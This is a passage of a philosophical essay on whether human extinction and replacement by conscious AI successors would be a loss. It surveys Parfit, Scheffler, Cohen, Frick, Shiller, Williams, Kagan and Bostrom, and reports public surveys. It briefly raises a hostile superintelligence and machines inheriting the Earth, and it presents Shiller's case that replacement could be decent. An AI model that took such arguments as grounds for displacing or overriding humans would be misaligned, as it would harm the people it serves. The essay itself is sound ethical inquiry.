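Now suppose that machines survive both wars, and that if humans are gone, the machines will live 500 trillion lives as good as the human ones would have been. The future then contains the same number of good lives after either war, and the wars again differ only by 80 million deaths. Someone who still thinks human extinction is far worse than those deaths cannot be relying on the number of good lives, and must believe that the machines' future lacks something about humans.

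### Losses that successors could make good

Torres lists several things besides welfare that could be lost. One is unfinished business, the projects that take humanity many generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Machines that inherited our libraries could continue our work and arrive at the same theory. But some projects have aims that include humans themselves. In 1971, the writer I. F. Clarke counted world peace and "the brotherhood of man" among humanity's unfinished business. Human extinction would end wars between humans, but nobody who worked for peace would consider that a success.

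Another alleged loss is moral agency. If we are alone in the universe, humans may be the only beings who can act because something is right. Only successors who could weigh moral reasons would preserve this ability. Torres's Salon article uses the term "normative extinction" for cases where humanity's successors lack some attribute that matters. The paperclip maker would be an example, but the machines in the gentle story would be one only if the attribute is being human.

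The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring a "second death" to everyone who has already died, because nobody would remember that they had lived. Machines could prevent this, and might remember more of the dead than we do, since almost nobody today can name a twelfth-century farmer. But people who hope to be remembered often want particular people to remember them. A grandmother who hopes her family will tell stories about her may not care whether a machine keeps her file.

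Hans Jonas (1979) gave moral agency a larger role. He argued that we have a duty to ensure that human beings exist, because humans are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do. In his view, this makes us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and that moral universe would disappear with us. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that we must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of human life.

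The existence of responsibility does not obviously create a duty to keep responsible beings in existence. People who make promises must keep them, but nobody has to ensure that there will always be people making promises. Even if Jonas can explain the difference, his argument seems to support preserving any beings that can bear responsibility, including the machines in the gentle story. He could try to tie responsibility more closely to human life by pointing to a newborn's helplessness, which is perhaps the plainest case of a demand on somebody else. Machines that were complete from their first day would have nothing like it, but they could still find a stranger in danger and have to decide whether to help.

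### Wanting what we value to last

Scheffler's infertility case, in which people despair because nobody will come after them, is about how extinction affects the people who see it coming. He also describes, in a passage that Torres quotes, "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to persist. Someone who claims to treasure a language but doesn't care whether anyone will speak it next century doesn't seem to treasure it much. We value singing, dancing, close friendships, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness. These are forms of human activity or depend on it, so if we value them, we will want humanity to go on.

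The connection between valuing something and wanting it to last has exceptions. People enjoy a holiday or a firework display without wanting it to go on forever, and a good novel would be worse if it never ended. Scheffler's word "approaching" allows for such cases, but he then needs a reason to think that human history is more like a language than a novel.

His list also consists of activities, and successors might sing and joke. How much this consoles us depends on how specifically we value things, and much of what people love is specific. Someone who loves music in general may be content if machines write some, but someone who loves flamenco would mourn its loss even if a hundred new kinds of music replaced it.

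Scheffler's argument gives reasons to people who already value human things. It doesn't show that the universe is worse without humans, and a machine that had never cared for flamenco could accept the whole argument without regretting their absence. But if humans decide whether to let successors replace them, reasons that apply to humans are relevant to the decision.

### Keeping a good thing when a better one is available

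The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we should care about particular valuable things, not merely about how much value there is. He defended a bias towards keeping what already has value, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly finer one. If only the amount of value mattered, the museum should do it, but Cohen's bias favours keeping the original. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Cohen with the philosopher Johann Frick because both stress conserving existing things of value.

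Cohen's argument directly answers Shiller, who argues as though a better life could replace a worse one. But a large enough gain can outweigh a bias towards the human future. In the example used to test Shiller's argument, the artificial future contains nine times as much welfare, so a bias that doubled the value of the human future would not justify choosing it. If humans keep only one per cent of the resources, however, the loss of welfare is so small that even a weak bias could justify it. Cohen's argument therefore supports keeping some humans much more strongly than it supports keeping the whole planet for them.

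Cohen's bias applies to things that exist, and the humans of 2300 do not exist yet. Everyone alive now will be dead by then, whether or not machines succeed us. The bias gives us a reason to continue the human line only if we treat humanity as a single existing thing that survives changes in its membership, as a choir does. Some people find it natural to value a choir apart from its singers, while others think they value only the singers and the music.

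The bias also isn't specific to humans. Once conscious machines exist, they too are existing things of value, so Cohen's reasoning would count against scrapping them to make room for more humans.

### The value of humanity itself

A thing has final value if it deserves to be valued for its own sake and not merely for what it leads to. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity itself has final value, and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response. His second reason can be set out in four steps:

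1. Humanity has final value.
2. When something has final value, we have reason to help it survive.
3. Humanity survives only if new people keep being born.
4. So we have reason to make sure that there are new generations.

The conclusion doesn't require us to create as many people as we can, because humanity survives whether it has one billion members or ten billion. Frick's second answer can therefore explain why extinction would be bad and still fit the common intuition that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

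Successors pose a problem for step 1. We would naturally say that humanity is valuable for such things as reason, morality, art and science, and good successors would have all of them. Frick's argument would then give us a reason to sustain beings with these abilities, but those beings could be machines. Someone who wants the argument to protect humans in particular can reply that two paintings may be equally beautiful for the same reasons, yet hanging one doesn't make up for burning the other. Humanity has a history that no other species will ever have, so its end would be a real loss, but this doesn't show how large the loss would be.

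James Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), objects that values of this kind can conflict with the welfare of future people. In an invented example, humanity's existence is worth 1,000 billion units however people's lives go, and 10 billion people will each live at −50, which is worse than not living at all. Adding their welfare of −500 billion leaves a total of +500 billion, so on this view we should keep humanity going in misery. Frick could avoid this by counting humanity's value only when people's lives are worth living. Fanciullo admits that views with additional values look more plausible at first, but concludes that we have reason to prefer a view on which extinction is bad because of the welfare of future lives.

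### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Humanity will end some day, if only because the stars will burn out. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when. Whether our species dies out in a thousand years or a million, somebody will be the last human, and the songs and friendships on Scheffler's list will disappear. The later date allows more generations, but that is an improvement only if it is better to have more of them, which a person-affecting view denies.

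Shiller finds the case for this view convincing and adds that it should be especially strong if something better replaces us. One objection is that every person dies too, yet dying at twenty is usually still worse than dying at eighty. Lenman could give the good reply that an early death is bad for the person who loses sixty years, but a species has no life of its own to go well or badly. The comparison works better for unfinished projects, since a species that dies out just before it understands the universe misses something it could have achieved by lasting longer.

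Lenman thinks we have reasons to care about human extinction, but that they are local and personal. People want someone to think about them and their work after they are gone, and he regards this as a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, although they can take it too far. Those who remember them need not be human. A historian might be happy with machine readers, but machines would not satisfy a couple who long for a grandchild.

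The philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons to prolong our species come from the particular attachments of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but that these will probably favour a quicker end eventually. Our descendants may therefore face a tragic conflict between what they owe to the people and projects they love and what they ought to do impartially. That conflict might come early if successors arrived who could make much better use of our resources.

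### Diversity and a token human population

Shiller doubts that the lives of gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales are as valuable as an average human's, yet we try to save these species. An opponent of replacement could say that humans also deserve to survive because they add to the variety of the world. Shiller grants that something of value would be lost if we covered the Earth with identical artificial beings, however happy they were, but he gives four replies to the argument.

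He first argues that artificial beings could be designed to be far more diverse than humans, who share much the same bodies and goals. This argument works if diversity means the number of different kinds, but not if the aim is to keep kinds that already exist. Most people who want to save pandas, for example, would not accept new species of robot as a replacement.

Shiller points out that humans have done enormous damage to natural diversity. If artificial people lived well on part of the Earth and returned the rest to nature, other species would be better off than they are on our present course. This is a strong reason for humans to use less land, but it supports their disappearance only if they can't be persuaded to use less.

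His third reply is that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. He compares this to disability, where we can value the presence of disabled people without concluding that we may disable someone. The comparison is weak, because a person we disable could have lived without the disability, whereas a human child could never have been an artificial one. Shiller relies on this fact about identity when he argues that harming future people is hard to distinguish from failing to benefit them. He could still say that it is unfair to give anyone a life far below the best available, but then the unfairness would not be that we made that person worse off.

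Finally, Shiller allows that we could keep "a token number of human beings around in small communities". He thinks that if the existence of a species has value, a token population is enough to secure that value.

A token population of 40,000, the highest of the estimates for a viable population, would keep *Homo sapiens* alive. But humans speak about 7,000 languages, and if the survivors were divided equally among them, each language would have fewer than six speakers. Most of the things on Scheffler's list come in thousands of local forms that would not survive such a reduction. In the example, one per cent of the resources would support 100 million people, enough for about 14,000 speakers per language. The diversity objection therefore gives Shiller's opponents a reason to ask for much more than a token population.

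Keeping people for the sake of diversity is also uncomfortable. The inhabitants of Shiller's small communities would presumably want to live for their own reasons. If they knew that they existed as specimens and that their numbers would never grow, their lives might go worse than human lives do now.

### Successors as insurance

The losses that successors can't make up for are a reason not to replace humanity by choice, but a much weaker reason not to have successors ready in case humanity dies out anyway. In 2024, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed preparing successors for that case. As Erler explains in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, they regard human extinction as tragic and want artificial successors only as a fallback if, for example, runaway climate change or an uncontrolled pandemic destroys us.

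Erler worries that preparing successors as insurance means accepting human extinction too soon. The effort might do more good if it went into preventing the catastrophe, including through AI safety research. He also doubts that the plan would work against a hostile superintelligence, which could interfere with the successors or want their computers for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might already be in place and able to fight back. Erler replies that if friendly machines were strong enough to do that, we would expect them to be able to save the humans too.

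He also defends the proposal by arguing that we can't be certain of avoiding every catastrophe, so it might be irresponsible not to plan for failure.

Suppose a future with humans is worth 1, a future with only the successors 0.5 and an empty future 0, and the risk of human extinction is 10%. Without successors or further prevention, the expected value is 0.9. If we spend the available money on prevention and cut the risk to 9%, the expected value rises to 0.91. If we instead spend it on successors as insurance against extinction, the expected value rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. Successors add much more than prevention here, but only because they are assumed to be worth so much. Lavazza and Vilaça consider successors with no conscious experience, and if such beings are worth nothing, creating them adds nothing to the expected value.

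Insurance can also make people careless. If having successors in reserve led governments to tolerate a 20% risk of extinction, the expected value would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, which would cancel the whole benefit. Erler's worry is easier to defend in this form. The people most likely to become careless would be those who had come to see the successors as nearly as good as us.

### How the public judges extinction

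Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him about the two wars. Philosophers often cited the comparison, but nobody had tested the prediction, according to Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested it in a 2019 paper of the same title. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. They then asked other participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable.

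Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying found extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants read versions with zebras as the victims, a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, or a reminder that survivors could have a long future. In a utopian version, the survivors eventually recovered and their descendants lived for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

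| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show how many participants found extinction uniquely bad. The two public samples had 1,251 and 855 participants, but the percentages in the last column come from only 28 and 37 people. The effect of sterilisation in the US sample was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future unless something draws their attention to it.

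The utopian version told participants that if everyone died, the world would lose both a wonderful future and all human knowledge and culture. Good successors could also provide a wonderful future, but we can't tell from the answers whether that loss mattered more to people than the loss of human achievements. None of the versions included successors. An experiment on succession would need a version in which every human dies and kind, happy machines carry on with our knowledge and culture intact.

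A later study found similar views on how bad extinction would be. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about humans going extinct within a hundred years. Between 66% and 70% said this would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Machines that continued our science might preserve that progress, but it is less clear whether they could count as "future generations."

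Surveys about AI are more relevant to the question of replacement. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites one in which 71% of Americans said sentient AIs should be treated with respect, while 85% said AIs should remain subservient to humans. People who want AIs to stay subservient are unlikely to want them in charge of the future. But the question was about AIs that live alongside humans, and some respondents might feel differently about AIs inheriting the Earth once no humans are left.

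Torres has also invited philosophers to answer about fifty questions on extinction, some of them about *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species. In the comments on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, one reader objected to the statement that a world without humanity would be good, because it could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with humans. Someone who admired the machines in the gentle story could accept the first claim and reject the second.

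## Is preferring our own species a prejudice?

Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google, attended Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). The two friends argued about whether intelligent machines threatened humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. Astral Codex Ten quotes Musk as answering, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

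Musk repeated the story in April 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. This is Musk's account, and even the date of the conversation is uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

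### The comparison with racism and sexism

The word "speciesism" comes from debates about animals. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, describes it as ignoring or discounting the interests of sentient beings (those that can feel) merely because they are not human. He thinks this bias resembles racism and sexism in important ways. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If two beings have similar interests, we should give those interests equal weight unless some morally relevant difference separates the beings.
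2. Race and sex are not morally relevant differences in themselves.
3. Species is a biological category too, and it is no more relevant in itself than race or sex.
4. So it is a prejudice to give a being's interests extra weight just because the being is human.

The argument allows us to treat beings differently when their interests differ. A dog has no interest in voting, so we do it no wrong by refusing it a ballot. But if a burn hurts a dog as much as it hurts a child, the argument implies that the two pains matter equally.

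The charge against Musk therefore assumes that the machines would have interests. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains "speciesist" as caring more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. But the AI might not be sentient, and if it felt nothing, most people would say it had no interests to discount. Even if it could feel, eight billion people's interest in staying alive would still count in full. Someone who rejects speciesism could think human extinction was fine only if something outweighed that interest.

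### Williams and the benevolent invaders

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought there was no cosmic point of view from which one species matters more than another. Humans matter more to us, and he found this unsurprising. A critic who says we should instead care about rationality or sentience has to explain why those properties are so important. If the critic answers that they matter to us, we can say the same about being human.

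Williams also thought this preference worked differently from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually make false claims, for instance about intelligence. People who favour humans rarely offer any further reason, because "it's a human being" already seems to be one. Hearing that a human is trapped in a burning building is enough for us to send the fire brigade. A teaching outline of the essay, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, objects that we would not make the same effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state, so what the individual is like also matters.

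Savulescu replies that racists could stop making false claims and still prefer their own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that Williams admitted the difference between racism and preferring humans didn't prove his case. But then the difference does little to defend preferring humans, since a racist who offered no excuses would be no better than one who did.

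Williams pointed to another difference, that oppressed groups of people eventually speak for themselves, while animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This difference supports his case against Singer, but it wouldn't hold for intelligent machines. A conscious machine could demand equal treatment and argue for it, so machines would resemble an excluded human group more closely than animals do.

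In Williams's most famous case, aliens who are wiser and better than we are conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. In the version he found most difficult, they would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Someone who cares only about the impartial good may have to collaborate with the aliens. Williams thought we could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its culture against a group that wanted to absorb it. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes his closing question, "Which side are you on?", and his warning that people who try to justify humanity before "a higher court" risk ending up hating it.

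Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He regards loyalty to the species as a tribal instinct, and would reject it in the far-fetched case where removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resisting aliens who came to kill us, but he also thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether morality could justify resistance.

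We can justify resisting the aliens in Williams's example without appealing to loyalty to our species. Aliens who rewrite people's minds without permission violate their autonomy, and they would wrong a planet of conscious robots in the same way. The example is a problem for someone who considers only how much good there is in the universe, but not for someone who believes in individual rights.

Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us, since we probably wouldn't be very bothered. Grau replies that by "human" we ordinarily mean one of our own kind, not a creature with a certain genetic code, and the silicon half would still be human in that sense. This is a good defence of Williams's view,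 but it makes that view less useful to opponents of AI successors, because machines that grew up in our families and mourned our dead might come to count as human too.

### Persons instead of humans

In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?*, Shelly Kagan doubts that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. Singer says that human and animal pains of equal intensity matter equally because "pain is pain". In a passage quoted by BioEdge, Kagan asks what the argument for this is. He thinks we would struggle to find anything but intuition to support drawing a moral line between sentient and nonsentient beings. If Singer can rely on intuition there, a speciesist can rely on the intuition that human pain matters more.

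The difficulty is that a sincere racist has intuitions too. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* objects to Kagan's account of what makes something a mere prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* agrees with Kagan that a speciesist need not be prejudiced, but offers a different argument because many philosophers have found Kagan's argument deeply unsatisfactory.

Kagan doesn't think most people are speciesists. He thinks they give extra weight to persons, roughly beings who can reason and are aware of themselves, and to beings who could have been persons. He calls this view modal personism. It could explain why people care more about a baby whose brain damage will prevent it from ever reasoning than about a dog with similar abilities, since only the baby could have been a person.

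It is hard to say who "could have been" a person. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan notes that Kagan's category includes only beings who had the potential to become persons and lost it. McMahan argues that including beings who still have that potential would give the view implausible implications about abortion and certain animals. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* questions whether Kagan can explain, without simply appealing to intuition, why it should matter what a being might have been.

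Even if Kagan is right, modal personism gives us no reason to prefer humans to successors who are themselves persons. It implies that a baby counts for more than a dog, but also that a machine that could reason, feel and think about its own future would count as much as we do.

### Preferring one's own family

Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as biologically hardwired. She also prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. In her view, successionists go wrong by denying this preference altogether. (She would accept extremely gradual change if each generation endorsed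 the next.)

Her example doesn't quite isolate the preference, because killing or sterilising strangers to make room for better people would be wrong too. A clearer example is a father who pays for his daughter's education even though the same money would do more for a gifted stranger. He violates nobody's rights, and few people would call him prejudiced.

The comparison is weaker for a whole species, because the father knows his daughter, has raised her and is responsible for her, while nobody has that relationship with eight billion people. Panickssery could point to patriotism, since people often care especially about fellow citizens they have never met. But citizens share institutions and obligations, and conscious machines living among us could share those too.

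Biology can explain a preference without justifying it. One commenter on Panickssery's post reports a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose them, which they work hard to set aside. Another calls the comparison with preferring humans misleading, because we needn't give up a preference that doesn't interfere with our other goals. The first commenter replies that favouring humans does interfere with theirs, since a world with no room for sentient AIs might contain less joy and variety. So Panickssery still needs a reason to endorse the preference, and the value we place on family relationships is a better reason than the fact that the preference evolved.

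### The alien fleet and the colonists

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tests the word "speciesist" by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill us. He bets that even Page would side with humanity. He also says it would be a very strange use of the word "racist" to apply it to a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. He concludes that basic rights matter more than how advanced the invaders are.

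The comparison is a good reply to anyone who calls people speciesists for not wanting to die, but it doesn't show that we may prefer humans. If a human fleet set out to exterminate a peaceful alien people, the same basic rights would count in favour of the aliens. Alexander's argument therefore depends on who is attacking whom.

It also doesn't apply to a peaceful succession. If a people disappeared because its members freely moved away and married outsiders, nobody would have violated their rights to life, liberty or property. The last members might still grieve for their language and songs, but they would have to appeal to something like the attachment to existing things that Scheffler and Cohen describe.

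### Three claims about humans

People who argue about speciesism often move between three claims without noticing.

| Claim | Does it need partiality? | Would it convince an impartial outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have a right not to be killed | No | Yes, if the outsider accepts that persons have rights |
| Humans may favour humans | Yes | The outsider could accept the permission without sharing the preference |
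| The future is impersonally better if it is human | No | Only with evidence that human lives, or humanity itself, are more valuable |

Musk testified that he asked Page about AI killing everyone. That question concerns the right to life, whereas Page's accusation was about favouring humans. Musk could give up every preference for his own species and still object to the killing. Successionists make a different mistake when they ask Panickssery why value should require "biological meat-humans". They are attacking the claim that a human future is impersonally better, which she doesn't make.

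That third claim could still be true. Frick's idea that humanity has value for its own sake would support it, and so would evidence that machines are not conscious. Williams could not accept it as stated, because he rejected the impersonal point of view. He argued that an observer who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer replies that such an observer would take on the world's happiness too. Grau doubts that this happiness would much console any sane being. But we can compare two futures without feeling everything in them, just as a doctor can judge which of two diseases is worse without having had either.

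### Permission and requirement

Permission to favour humans is different from a duty to favour them. A father may spend his money on his daughter's education, but he must feed her. If we had a duty to favour our species, a person who preferred the machines would be a kind of traitor, as the question "Which side are you on?" suggests. If we only have permission, that person does nothing wrong by hoping that the machines succeed us.

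The family comparison supports a permission to favor our own species much better than a duty to do so. Parents owe their children special care largely because they brought them into the world or agreed to raise them, and nobody makes such a commitment to *Homo sapiens*. We may have duties to keep the planet livable for children who already exist, but those duties come from the children's needs rather than their species.

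Even if we are only permitted, not required, to prefer our own species, that is enough to answer Shiller, who hopes we will see replacement as the decent thing to do. People who want human grandchildren can decline to be replaced without having to show that their grandchildren will be better than his artificial people.

### A neutral judge

Suppose a judge who is neither human nor machine has to allocate an empty planet that nobody owns. Humans living there would have a total welfare of 60, and machines would have 100. If each group counts its own welfare double, humans compare 120 with 100 and machines compare 200 with 60, so each group wants the planet for itself. The judge has no reason to double either number, so if she goes by total welfare, she gives the planet to the machines.

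Panickssery accepts a similar point in a reply to a commenter. She says it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects them to agree only that everyone should be free to prefer their own family and that it is good for our species to exist. The judge could accept that freedom without sharing our preference for our own species.

But the judge shouldn't ignore our attachments. If losing the planet would make humans miserable enough to subtract 50 from the total, and the machines wouldn't mind losing it, giving it to the machines yields 50 and giving it to humans yields 60. She would then choose humans because she counts everyone's disappointment, including any the machines would feel. Partiality gives humans a reason to want the planet, but it doesn't make a human planet better from her point of view.

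### A descendant a thousand generations away

Your descendant a thousand generations from now would live about 25,000 years in the future. The share of your genes passed down a single line of descent halves on average with each generation, so it is about one in a thousand after ten generations and practically zero after a thousand. You would never meet this descendant, and the two of you might not share a language, a religion or a single custom.

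A defender of the family comparison could say that concern passes from each generation to the next. You care about your daughter, she will care about her son, and you want the people she loves to do well. But if each generation preserves 99% of the concern, only 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one part in 23,000, remains after a thousand generations. This kind of partiality gives us a strong reason to protect our grandchildren but almost no reason to prefer distant humans to distant machines.

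Loyalty to the species doesn't have to fade in this way, because a human in 25,000 years is as much a member of *Homo sapiens* as we are. That makes it more useful to someone who wants humanity to last, but it rests on Williams's appeal to a shared identity rather than on the relationships that made the family comparison attractive. We would have to defend that appeal on its own merits. People alive in 25,000 years could also be partial to one another, whatever we think of them.

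### Successors who harm nobody

Suppose conscious machines already exist and want to settle a distant galaxy that humans will never visit. They would be happy there and never return, and we would lose nothing by their leaving. Would humanity be justified in forbidding this simply because the settlers are not human?

Partiality allows us to do more for those we love. A father may pay for his daughter's education, for example, but he may not keep the neighbours' children out of school. Vetoing the machines' settlement would likewise make them worse off without helping any human. We could have other grounds for stopping them, such as doubt about whether they would really stay away, but those grounds would apply equally to dangerous human settlers.

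One commenter under Panickssery's post proposes a division of this kind, in which people who want an ordinary life with family and friends get everything within a billion light years, and people with impartial, transhumanist values get the rest. Another estimates that we can reach only about 10 billion light years. If so, the first group would get a thousandth of the reachable volume, which is still an immense amount of space.

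A third commenter objects that some disagreements can't be settled by dividing up space. Someone who hates animal suffering won't accept it in one galaxy just because everyone in another is vegan. This is a good objection to the idea that distance solves every moral problem, but it doesn't support a veto on happy successors. If the distant machines tortured one another, their suffering would give us a reason to intervene, as it would if they were human.

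Refusing to build the machines is easier to defend than stopping them once they exist. No machine is worse off if we never create it, at least on a person-affecting view, and humans may have better uses for their time and resources. But if some humans want to build harmless successors at their own expense, the rest of us need a better reason to stop them than our preference for humans.

### What partiality could not license

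A mother can feed her own child first, but this doesn't entitle her to steal another child's dinner. Similarly, partiality toward our own species would not permit us to kill or enslave conscious machines, take what rightfully belonged to them, or create them to live in misery for our convenience.

Even a justified preference for our own species would not allow us to ignore the interests of machines. Suppose we may count human welfare double, and we could prevent 100 units of agony in a machine by giving a human a headache of 1 unit. We would compare 100 with 2, and we should prevent the agony. A weight large enough to reverse that result would look very much like the prejudice that Singer condemns.

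The same limits apply to partiality toward other kinds of beings. A superintelligence could not justify killing us by appealing to loyalty to machines. The colonists in Alexander's comparison were free to care most about their own children, but this gave them no right to other people's land.

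## Becoming posthuman compared with being replaced

Someone partial to humans could still welcome successors if they were changed humans. The being who settles another star system in 500 years might have your memories and sense of humour, and might even be you. That sounds much better than being replaced by machines, but explaining why is harder than it looks.

### Bostrom's case for growing up

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He lists three: staying healthy and active, thinking and understanding, and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotions. A woman who was still fit at 300 but otherwise ordinary would therefore be posthuman. A machine with a superhuman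 intellect would also meet the definition, but Bostrom's argument is about humans who become posthuman.

Bostrom claims that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people alive today there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. The second claim needs its own defence because a dolphin's life may be excellent even though turning into a dolphin would be bad for you. He sets aside whether the technology would work, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

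Bostrom makes much of his argument through a story in which you are gradually enhanced. Your knee stops hurting, difficult books start to make sense, and you play the saxophone and work on a novel instead of watching four hours of television a day. At 170, you play games and have conversations that no unenhanced person could follow. Bostrom thinks people already want much of this. In a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without cigarettes, alcohol or stress. He suspects that people who name a lower age are imagining poor health.

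The early part of the story is convincing because we can judge the changes for ourselves. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine posthuman life soon fades, so our approval of the first changes is weak evidence that the last ones would be good.

### Agar's case for staying human

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues that the value of an experience depends partly on the species of whoever has it, so we have a strong reason to remain human. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) explains that Agar objects to radical enhancement but not to moderate improvements that stay within the range of the best-functioning humans. Radical enhancement could turn us into a new species, and Agar sees no evidence that posthumans would share our values, relationships or culture. He admires how people respond to adversity and stay close to one another for decades, and doubts that beings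 who had abolished adversity and kept expanding their minds would do either.

Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying things such as chess and quantum physics. Bronstein sides with Agar against this view, pointing out that few humans enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair as chimpanzees do, even though the two species are closely related. But a chimpanzee that became human would gain music and novels in exchange, and it isn't obvious that the chimpanzee would be worse off.

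Bostrom considers a similar objection, that becoming posthuman might do a human no good, just as growing into a rhododendron would do a clover no good. He replies that a clover has interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas a person can want to change and have good reasons for wanting it. For example, the fact that we need sleep now is no reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need it.

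This is a good answer to anyone who thinks our species alone determines what is good for us. It's less effective if Agar appeals to the particular things people already love. Bostrom grants that becoming posthuman might be bad for a man whose wife deeply wants him to stay human, but he treats this as a special case. His own story suggests that such conflicts are more common. In it, as you improve, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who discuss more important things than football. Bostrom counts this as progress, but a reader who loves those old friends might see it as a loss.

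### One hundred small steps

Suppose beings that differ from us in a hundred ways could come about through either of two histories. In one, each generation of parents makes a single change to its children and approves of the result, so the process takes about 2,500 years. In the other, engineers build exactly the same beings today and humans have no more children. Panickssery opposes succession but would accept extremely gradual change that each generation endorsed. This position requires a moral difference between the two histories.

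Descent alone doesn't seem to explain much of the difference. In a third history, parents make all hundred changes at once in embryos that they then carry to term. These children descend from humans as directly as anyone does. But people who dislike being replaced would probably find this only slightly better than the engineers' version, because the children would still be strangers.

Memory, if it means knowing about us, is no better a reason to prefer the slow history. Engineers could give the new beings all our books and recordings on their first day, while the hundredth generation of the slow history might have forgotten that we existed. But generations in the slow history overlap, so everybody grows up among people nearly like them and grows old among people who still understand their jokes. This matters to those who live through the change, and it would spare them much of the despair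 that Scheffler expects of a last generation.

Each generation can approve of the next without approving of where the process ends, which is a problem for endorsement, the most natural answer. Suppose each of a hundred generations makes one change to its children, and would accept descendants up to ten changes away from itself but be horrified by any further away. Every generation approves of its children, yet the first ninety would be horrified by the final beings. Each change may also alter the values that people use to judge the next one.

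Small steps give people a chance to notice mistakes. If each generation has a 10% chance of recognising an early mistake, the chance that a hundred generations all miss it is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000. But suppose the mistake slowly weakened people's sympathy for others, and after five generations nobody could see what was missing. The chance that it goes unnoticed is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. Gradual change therefore protects us much less against errors that damage our descendants' judgement than against errors they would still recognise.

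### Whether the same person survives

Nobody lives for 2,500 years in the slow history, so individual survival can't be the reason it is better than replacement. Individual survival does matter if one person lives through all hundred changes.

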